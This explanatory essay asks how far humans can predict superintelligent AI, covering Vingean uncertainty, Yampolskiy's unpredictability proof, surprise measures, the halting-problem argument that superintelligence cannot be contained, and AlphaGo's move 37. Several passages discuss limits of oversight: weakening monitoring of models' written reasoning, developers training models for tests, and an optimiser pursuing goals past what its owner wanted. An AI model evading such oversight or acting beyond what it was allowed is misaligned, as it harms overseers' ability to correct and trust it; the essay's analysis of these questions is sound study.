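# Unforeseen capabilities and unfamiliar decision-making in superintelligent AI: how much can humans predict?

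## What superintelligence means and what there is to predict about it

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. But in *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe human-level AI as a target that many of the largest AI organisations hope to reach within a decade, and they see no strong reason for progress to stop there. A superintelligence might gain unexpected abilities, solve problems in ways nobody had considered and make decisions its makers did not anticipate. Researchers disagree about how much of this people can predict. Their evidence comes from machines that have already surpassed or surprised experts in some area: chess and Go programs, circuits designed by computer search, and language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained further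 to answer questions and carry out tasks.

### Superintelligence and superhuman systems

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field. He counted social skill and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it is made of, which could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are worse than a single brain at many tasks. Bostrom's example is that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

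Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, set a higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom does. Their system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010, since otherwise the humans could in principle build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem. A system that met Bostrom's bar would already be hard to predict. If it met the higher one, even an entire research field pooling its efforts might fail to anticipate what it would come up with.

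A system that outperforms every human in only one field is superhuman in that field. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) ranks such systems in a table adapted from an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues. The top rank, for programs that outperform all humans at a narrow task, includes the chess program Stockfish, the board-game program AlphaZero and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, is one rank lower, among systems that match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Genewein and colleagues call AlphaGo superhuman without qualification, so the boundary is not entirely clear. Both works describe all these programs as falling short of superintelligence.

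The AI of December 2026 lies somewhere between Stockfish and Bostrom's definition. The strongest models work across many fields, and their best results are beyond most specialists. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The strongest models still struggle with ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on its own staff's jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later reported that none of six models, including the two strongest,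 met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The unevenness also appears within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well the company's coding agents do AI research (an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models, so the first rate would have been a poor guide to the second.

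### Capability, method and choice

People can predict that someone else will perform a feat they can't perform themselves. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, is therefore too quick to call it "by definition unpredictable by us" because it could perform intellectual feats beyond any person or group. "Unpredictable" may also mean quite different things.

Capability is what a system can do, method is how it does it, and choice is what it decides to do. Someone locked out of a flat may be uncertain about all three when calling a locksmith. Capability is whether the locksmith can open the door, method is whether the job will take a pick, a drill or a climb through the kitchen window, and choice is whether the locksmith will open up for a stranger who has no proof of living there. A customer may be quite sure that the door will open without knowing which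 tool the locksmith will use.

Chess programs show the same split between capability and method. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that a person playing against Stockfish cannot foresee its moves but can easily foresee who will win. Theorists call this combination Vingean uncertainty. It relies on knowing Stockfish's aim, which we know because its programmers built it to win. If we think a system is highly capable but are unsure of its aims, we can predict only that it will probably get whatever it pursues.

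*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) divides a machine's potential advantages into those that come from faster processing and larger memory and those that come from a better architecture or better learning algorithms. Bostrom thought the second kind harder to predict and possibly more important. For example, an engineer can estimate how many pages a faster computer will read in an hour, but would find it much harder to estimate what a machine with a better way of learning would notice in those pages.

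### Foresight and hindsight

A person has foresight of a method if they could have described it before the system used it, and hindsight if they can follow it after seeing it. Riddles work because their answers are hard to guess but obvious once told. A method that nobody predicted may likewise be ordinary, so surprise alone is weak evidence about whether people could have supervised the system that found it.

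People who fail to foresee a solution may still understand it afterwards, to varying degrees. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, gives the example of 11th-century people who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, even if none of them had thought of it. They would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution without an explanation or a working model, because they don't know the physics behind it. If somebody switched on a real one, they would feel the cold air and know that it worked. Some of them would presumably understand why after studying the physics of gases for long enough.

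People overseeing an AI system need different precautions for each of these degrees. Experts who can recognise a good plan when they read it can approve or reject it before the system acts. If they can recognise success only afterwards, they have to let the system act first, which is acceptable for a chess move but may not be for a change to a power grid. Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check each step of a suitably written proof even if no person understands the idea behind it.

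### How developers train a neural network

People can often find out how an ordinary computer program works by reading its code, but a trained neural network has no code that explains its method, because of how developers make it.

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. At first the weights are random and the output is nonsense. To train a language model, developers give the network a passage of text, and it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 2%. The training program computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 3.9 for a probability of 2%, about 0.7 for 50%, and zero for complete certainty. The program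 then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this process over trillions of words. The pretraining loss is the average loss on text the model has not seen, and it measures how badly the model predicts.

A second stage usually follows, in which the model attempts questions or tasks, the developers (or another program) score the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Board-game programs can learn in much the same way from wins and losses.

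Developers choose the network's layout, the data and the score, but they do not write the steps by which the finished model adds two numbers or plans a piece of software. Those steps form in the weights during training because they lower the loss or raise the score. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed" and compares the study of a trained network to neuroscience. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside the network, but they cannot describe its overall working in a way that they can fully understand. Pachocki also writes that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

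This uncertainty extends to a model's choices. Developers can reward honest or cautious behaviour during training, but they lack a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it has learned to new situations. Pachocki considers this the fundamental difficulty in making AI systems behave as people want.

### Emergent abilities and alien methods

An emergent ability is one that smaller or earlier models lack, that larger or later models have, and that nobody predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, a company might train five models, each ten times the size of the last, and find that only the fifth can unscramble a jumbled word. The ability is emergent if the developers did not predict this, but it is new without being emergent if they predicted it by fitting a curve to other measurements of the first four models. Emergence in this sense depends partly on the forecasters,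 so an ability can stop counting as emergent when there is a better forecast or a finer test.

Writers use "alien" loosely, and the word suggests hostility. Pachocki applies it to machine intellect as a whole, arguing that it arises from a fundamentally different process from the human kind. A narrower sense is easier to test. A method or choice is alien if the system reached it by a route that competent humans do not use and cannot readily follow. Both conditions must hold, so a shortcut that no taxi driver had tried, but that any of them could follow on a map, is new but not alien. Hostility is not part of the definition, so a harmless bridge design could be alien, while a fraud that any accountant would recognise is not.

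Genewein and colleagues leave open whether an unfamiliar origin leads to unfamiliar methods. They discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much their brains can process, so they have to compress the world into coarse concepts. A machine with fast input and output is under no such pressure, and might form very different concepts or few at all. However, models trained on vast amounts of human writing do seem able to reason with human concepts, at least to some degree. Lawrence's argument is a reason to look for alien methods, but only examining particular systems can establish whether they use them.

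### From weaker systems to a superintelligence

Every available case concerns a system weaker than a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues extrapolate from today's systems, but acknowledge that a superintelligence could be very different from what this suggests. They also reason down from a mathematical ideal, an agent that performs as well as possible on average across all tasks that a computer could pose. No computer can run this agent, but it helps to establish some limits, and Genewein and colleagues insist that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Because such limits apply to any system, they give little idea of what a particular one will do.

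An example from a weaker system therefore needs an argument for why it applies to a stronger one. That argument is usually better when experts could not follow the weaker system's method, which is some reason to doubt that they would follow a far more capable system. If they could follow it, that is little reason to expect them to follow its successors. Even the stronger inference can fail, because a weak system may be baffling because it is clumsy, and a more capable one may explain itself better. Anthropic's testers found that its newest models communicate more clearly than the previous ones. Pachocki, by contrast, reports that OpenAI's ability to monitor its models through their written reasoning is diminishing as they grow more capable. Both observations may be correct, since a model can give clear answers without providing a reliable view of the reasoning behind them.

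How far a case generalizes also depends on its setting. Arbital uses the example of tic-tac-toe, where people can learn perfect play, so even a flawless opponent can only draw against them. Results from a closed game with fixed rules may therefore understate what a capable system could find in the open world, where nobody has a list of the possible moves.

### Questions to put to each case

Stories about surprising machines tend to improve in the retelling, and many of them omit what anyone had expected beforehand. A case becomes usable as evidence once it has answers to these questions:

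- What did people expect, and who were they? A prediction that a specialist wrote down in advance is worth more than a general feeling of astonishment afterwards.
- What happened, and did it concern a capability, a method or a choice?
- Could experts follow it afterwards, and how long did that take them?
- What explains the surprise?

The last question has several possible answers. The system may have been more skilled than the people watching it, or it may have explored possibilities that people find hard to handle. Arbital points out that a program that does the latter can produce strategies people fail to predict, even if it is less competent than a human overall. Most anecdotes about surprising algorithms, according to Arbital, fit this description.

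Random variation is another possible explanation. Language models normally select words partly at random, so the same model may behave differently when given the same task twice, and a startling result may occur in only one attempt in a hundred.

Finally, observers may have measured capabilities badly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded for the testing organisation METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Hong and colleagues list some reasons why test scores mislead: test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, they often calibrate tests against earlier AI systems rather than people, and developers sometimes train a model for the test. If nobody tests for an ability until a year after it emerges, it can seem to have appeared suddenly.

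The reason a system surprised people determines what the case implies about a superintelligence. Surprise that comes from greater skill should grow as systems improve, while surprise that comes from a different way of searching may grow or shrink, depending on how the next system searches. If the surprise came from random variation, repeated trials would show how often each result occurs. Better tests would remove some of the surprises altogether.

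## The argument that a smarter agent cannot be predicted

Anyone who could predict everything a smarter agent would do could do the same things, and would then be just as smart. Writers on superintelligence have used versions of this argument to argue that a superintelligent AI's decisions will be unpredictable. The argument works well for the exact moves of a chess program, but it rules out much less prediction than it seems to.

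### Wiener and Vinge

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. One of his examples was checkers programs that adjusted their play by studying earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer, and people who had faced these programs described their play as original.

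Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand every part of such a machine's behaviour, but a fast machine could finish its task long before they did. He imagined a bottle factory running on a program that maximises output. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted the business.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge went further. His view grew out of a problem he had in writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of it. He never wrote his planned story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is a genius, but still has to come up with the genius's ideas. Vinge applied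 the same thought to history in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that people would have to discard their existing models when greater-than-human intelligence arrived, and that science-fiction writers who tried to see past that point felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind of roughly human quality running much faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He doubted that a thousand years of thinking would give a dog any human insight. Wiener's hope that people would eventually catch up seems reasonable for a weakly superhuman machine, because people could in principle have the same thoughts given more time, but it is less secure for a strongly superhuman one.

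Some of Vinge's readers thought people could predict more than he claimed. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a reply by Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing superintelligences to follow economic logic. Bostrom also suggested that people might forecast the distant future by working out what values the builders of the first superintelligence would hold. This assumes that the builders can give a system the values they choose, which Pachocki's account of how developers train models gives reason to doubt. The physicist Michael Nielsen replied more cautiously that predictions would become less reliable, but that the laws of physics would still rule out some possibilities.

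### Vingean uncertainty

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote several blog posts on what people can know about an agent more skilled than they are. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. At each junction he doesn't know which way the friend will turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. To be confident of this, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, drives competently and knows the streets, but he doesn't need to know the route or even where in the city they started.

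Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought this unremarkable. They pointed out, correctly, that a process can have a predictable end and unpredictable steps without being intelligent. A pinball bounces unpredictably but ends up in the hole at the bottom. If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature, but nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

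A thought experiment on Arbital shows how a skilled player that is hard to predict differs from a random one. Suppose a forecaster watches Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and assigns a probability to every legal move before each turn. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The forecaster's predictions of the next move are the same for both programs, yet the forecaster expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move the forecaster considered unlikely is probably a good one that the forecaster missed if Deep Blue plays it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

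One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where a pinball will end up. A forecaster cannot predict the winner of Deep Blue's game in the same way, because the odds the forecaster gives to each move leave out the knowledge that Deep Blue picks moves for their consequences. This difference exists only because the forecaster cannot calculate those consequences. Someone who could calculate every possible game to its end would know which moves win without relying on Deep Blue's reputation.

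Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move in any position could play at least as well by copying its moves. Programmers who build a superhuman chess program therefore cannot foresee its exact moves "without machine aid". Similarly, an AI that designs a more capable successor would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

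The qualification about machine aid matters because the principle depends on how much time and equipment the predictor has. A reader of the article objected that a person could get every move right by carrying out all of Deep Blue's computations with pen and paper. This would take longer than a lifetime.

### Cognitive uncontainability and rich domains

Yudkowsky later used a broader term, "cognitive uncontainability", for cases where people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Uncontainability always depends on the setting. In his example on Arbital, a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock over the pieces.

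Superior intelligence is the usual reason to expect an agent to be unpredictable, but an unusual search method can also make it hard to predict. A program that tries a million random arrangements of parts may find a working machine that no engineer would have drawn, even though it cannot design anything on purpose. People may therefore fail to predict an agent that is no smarter than they are, so the converse of Vinge's Principle does not hold.

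Either kind of surprise is possible only in a sufficiently rich domain. The short encyclopedia entry *rich domain* defines a domain as rich to the extent that it is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and that its known rules do not let people easily establish that some event is impossible. The entry ranks tic-tac-toe in the real world as richer than Go as an abstract game, because a real player can do things that are not moves. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess game that include annoying the opponent, offering them candy and switching the pieces when they look away.

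That article argues that people should give any superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable, unless it is restricted to questions about what is mathematically provable. No calculation supports the number, so it is best read as a recommendation about how cautious to be. Some real domains are also understood well enough to support firm predictions. Yampolskiy quotes the example of chemistry, whose rules are known so precisely that no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

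### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn the argument into a theorem. By unpredictability he means that people cannot "precisely and consistently" foresee which actions an intelligent system will choose, even when they know its ultimate goals. He then gives a proof by contradiction, which means assuming the opposite of a claim and deriving something impossible:

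1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person can then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. A person is therefore as smart as something smarter than any person. This is impossible, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

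Given Yampolskiy's definition, the supposition in step 2 must be that the person predicts every decision exactly. Refuting it shows only that everyone would sometimes be wrong. Someone who correctly predicted 999 out of every 1,000 decisions would not contradict the theorem. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance, and argues only that their accuracy has a limit.

Many decisions are easy to predict because the situation leaves little choice. A chess player in check with one legal move will play it (or resign), whether the player is a child or Stockfish. Other problems are so easy that greater intelligence doesn't change the answer. If a superintelligence wants to help someone who asks for the sum of 17 and 25, it will presumably answer 42.

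Step 4 is also doubtful, because predicting a decision need not take the ability that produced it. A receptionist who has worked for a surgeon for twenty years may know which patients the surgeon will agree to operate on, but cannot perform the operations. Chess makes step 4 look more plausible than it is, because a chess player only chooses moves, so someone who could predict every move a chess program would choose could play as well as the program. Even then, they would have to predict what the program would do in the positions they face in their own games, and predicting its moves in the games it plays itself would not be enough.

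The proof also treats intelligence as a single scale on which a person is either above or below the machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar better than people do and calculators are better at arithmetic. People can still predict a good deal about bats. Even Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence allows exceptions, and predicting a particular machine could be one of them, especially for people who had studied it for years.

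Tools weaken the conclusion further. Suppose that developers run a copy of a system an hour before the original, with the same inputs and random numbers. They could predict the original's decisions from the copy's without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy could reply that the developers and the copy together are as smart as the original, so his theorem still holds for unaided people. But people seldom make difficult predictions unaided, and weather still counts as predictable even though meteorologists need computers to forecast it. To use this method, developers must be able to run the copy safely and know the inputs in advance, which they can't do if the system will spend a month negotiating with strangers.

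The essay *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to improve the proof by replacing decisions with world models. A more intelligent agent has a more accurate model of its surroundings. Predicting the agent means predicting what follows from that model, and the essay argues that a predictor with a worse model cannot do this. One objection is that the predictor might compensate by using a faster or simpler method. The essay replies that training also pushes intelligent agents towards speed and simplicity, and that artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

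But the predictor only needs to reproduce the parts of the model that affect the decision. A tourist with a crude map can predict that a taxi driver who knows every alley will cross the river by the only bridge. The essay's weaker claim, that exact prediction becomes harder as agents become more intelligent, is more convincing than its claim that exact prediction becomes impossible.

With these corrections, Yampolskiy's result comes close to Vinge's Principle. If a skill consists only of choosing well, and perfect play is out of reach, an unaided person cannot predict a better player's choices accurately enough to play as well. Yampolskiy's paper also cites evidence that exact prediction is not always necessary. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some are so complex that the only way to learn their exact future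 is to run them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler rules that ignored the small details could still reproduce the large-scale behaviour of such systems.

### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy proposes to measure unpredictability with a quantity called Bayesian surprise, which is easy to confuse with a simpler one called surprisal. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise.

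The surprisal of an event depends only on the probability *p* that the observer gave it:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

Surprisal is measured in bits, using the same formula as the training loss described earlier but with a base-2 logarithm instead of a natural one. If a forecaster gives a chess move a 10% probability and the program plays it, the surprisal is about 3.3 bits. If the forecaster gives the program a 99% chance of winning and it wins, the surprisal is about 0.014 bits. Over a game in which the program makes 40 such moves, Vingean uncertainty shows up as about 133 bits of surprisal from the moves and almost none from the result.

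Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, developed it to study what people look at. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M about the world, and after seeing some data D revises it to P(M|D). Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two sets of beliefs, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

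Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M|D) × log₂ ( P(M|D) / P(M) )

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. Itti and Baldi named the base-2 unit a "wow", as *Novelty or Surprise?* explains.

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can rank the same events in opposite orders. Suppose a spectator watches an unfamiliar program play a grandmaster and thinks it equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong program would win 99% of the time and a weak one 1%. The program begins with a move that either kind would play 10% of the time. The surprisal is 3.3 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because the spectator has learned nothing about the program's strength. The program then wins. The spectator had given this a probability of 50%, so the surprisal is only 1 bit. But the spectator is now 99% sure that the program is strong, so the Bayesian surprise is 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.5), or about 0.92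 bits.

The remaining 0.08 bits measure how uncertain the win still looks after the spectator has revised those beliefs. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives the general rule that surprisal is Bayesian surprise plus this remaining uncertainty. For the opening move, all 3.3 bits are remaining uncertainty.

*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes Itti and Baldi's example of a television screen that fills with static. Each pattern of dots is extremely improbable, so the surprisal stays high for as long as the static lasts. The viewer learns something when the static first appears, but very little from the patterns that follow.

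Bayesian surprise is therefore an odd choice for measuring unpredictability. Someone who has lost to Stockfish a hundred times learns almost nothing about its strength from the next game, however hard its moves are to guess. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) criticises surprisal for confusing improbability with a gain in knowledge, and Bayesian surprise for shrinking as an observer's beliefs become harder to shift. The criticism of surprisal matters little when the aim is only to record how badly someone predicted a move, so surprisal seems the better measure for that purpose.

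Yampolskiy also suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence between predictor and agent. This cannot be right for single moves. If there are 20 legal moves and a novice gives each a 5% chance, the surprisal is 4.3 bits whether the player is a club champion or Stockfish. Yudkowsky, who describes his own chess as weak, writes that he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, but would expect them to differ in how often they win.

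### The argument from the halting problem

Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) quotes this remark and argues that for some questions no amount of calculation would be enough.

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect checker that can always correctly determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T, we can build a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful if and only if T finishes, so the checker's answer would also tell us whether T finishes. But Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can determine this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting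 problem. The perfect checker therefore cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody could guarantee that it would stay contained.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns a procedure that must work for every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can still predict whether some programs will halt. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes this its main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved important properties of much larger programs. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

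Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that formal proofs about software work only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty would have the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that developers could design a system not to run arbitrary programs, and that the system could be superintelligent without running them. A time limit would also remove the logical obstacle, because anyone can find out whether a program finishes within an hour by running it for an hour.

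CSER makes the stronger argument about what is possible in principle, but it concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice. Neural networks are a good example. A language model performs a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each word, so the calculation is certain to finish. But researchers cannot yet tell from the weights what the model will do in situations they have not tested.

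### Yudkowsky and Soares's position

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book against building superintelligence, say on the website If Anyone Builds It that a superintelligence's behaviour is impossible to predict "in some respects, but not in every respect." They expect that, as with Stockfish, the smarter an AI system acting in the real world is, the harder it will be to predict exactly what it does, and the easier it will be to predict that it achieves its goal.

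This claim is less useful when nobody knows the system's goals. Arbital's partial reply is that explorers who found an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables could infer that its builders were moving energy efficiently, even without knowing what the energy was for. An observer might also infer an agent's goals from its past results. Such inferences are riskier for a trained model in unfamiliar conditions.

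Greater intelligence makes success more predictable only where skill decides the result. It does not improve the odds of picking the winning numbers in a fair lottery. If two equally capable systems have incompatible goals, an observer who knows both goals still cannot say which system will succeed. To predict an outcome confidently, an observer must know something about the task and the opposition.

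Even a correct prediction of the outcome leaves out most of what people would want to know. "Stockfish wins" is consistent with an enormous number of final positions, which hardly matters in chess because players care mainly about the result. In the real world, people also care about side effects. Yampolskiy points out that there are endless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. For example, a passenger who is sure of reaching the airport still doesn't know whether the driver will run a red light on the way.

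## Chess and Go programs that surpassed their teachers

Chess and Go provide the clearest records of people facing a more skilled machine. Players write down every move, the rules determine who won, and anyone can replay a position years later.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. No computer can check every continuation. Earlier Go programs played at the level of strong amateurs, and experts had thought programs were at least a decade away from beating a professional. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the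 European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations. One of them, the policy network, assigned a probability to each legal move. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It then correctly predicted the human player's next move in 57% of positions it had not seen.

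Its value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. To produce training data for it, DeepMind let a copy of the policy network improve by playing earlier versions of itself. The improved copy then played against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game.

During a match, AlphaGo built a tree of possible moves and replies by repeating these steps many times:

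1. Start from the current position and follow the most promising move at each turn, until the path reaches a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. Use the policy network to give each possible next move a probability.
3. Evaluate the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game in which a much cruder policy plays both sides.
4. Update the average value of every move along the path.

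The "most promising" move in step 1 is the one with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus:

bonus ∝ P / (1 + N)

P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. When the search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

The bonus directs the search towards moves a person would play, but each move's bonus shrinks every time the search tries that move. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 30% and another 0.01%. If the two moves otherwise score equally, the search will try the first about 3,000 times before the second has as large a bonus. The program can still choose an unlikely move, but only if that move scores very well once the search tries it.

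### Move 37 and move 78

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. By the conventional view, this gave Lee too much territory along the side. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

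The move surprised Lee and the commentators. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He later said he had wondered whether the moves he knew were the right ones.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move, because the policy network had learned from human games. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey reasons that the search must have given the move a very high value to overcome such a low probability. Bailey also points out that the search involved random sampling, so the same program might not have played the move again.

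The 1-in-10,000 figure is less remarkable than it sounds. If 200 of the 250 legal moves in a position each have that probability, a human will play one of them about once every 50 turns. Most such moves will be mistakes, but Move 37 was a good one that helped AlphaGo win the game.

Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google DeepMind. AlphaGo had been ahead until then, but it responded badly and lost. Aja Huang, one of its developers, said a few months later that the team had fixed the weakness.

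So experts had misjudged AlphaGo's capability by about a decade before the matches, and during the matches they failed to foresee how it would play. Move 37 meets the first condition for an alien move, because competent humans did not play that way. It less clearly meets the second, which is that competent humans cannot readily follow the move. Players of all levels have since studied it, and later experiments tested how well experts can learn from such programs.

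### Learning without human games

AlphaGo began by learning from human games, but AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from the rules alone, and AlphaZero extended the approach to chess. KataGo, a free Go program that many professionals use for study, learns in much the same way.

Such a program starts with random network weights and plays against itself. On each turn, a search improves on the network's first guess at a good move. Training then adjusts the network to imitate the search's choice and to predict the game's winner. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Human habits no longer determine which moves the search tries first.

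*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, an improved version of AlphaGo, 89 games to 11. Master had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Ke said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Ke may have been too hard on human players. *Hybrid social learning* describes research that replayed 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The players' moves matched the program's choices more often in later games than in earlier ones. Matches rose steeply once such programs became public in 2017, but people had been slowly approaching the same moves before they had programs to copy.

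*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found a similar overlap inside the chess networks. Simple formulas could calculate many familiar chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found less overlap in a different network of grandmaster strength. That network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations alien. The test shows that familiar concepts are harder to find there, but not that people couldn't understand whatever has replaced them.

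### Predicting the winner and predicting the moves

Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo system, a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and a player rated 800 points above has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, puts AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and the best humans below 3,900. At that gap, a top professional should win about one game in 1,600. The exact figure is unreliable because AlphaGo Zero's rating came from games between programs, but the gap is large enough to predict who will win.

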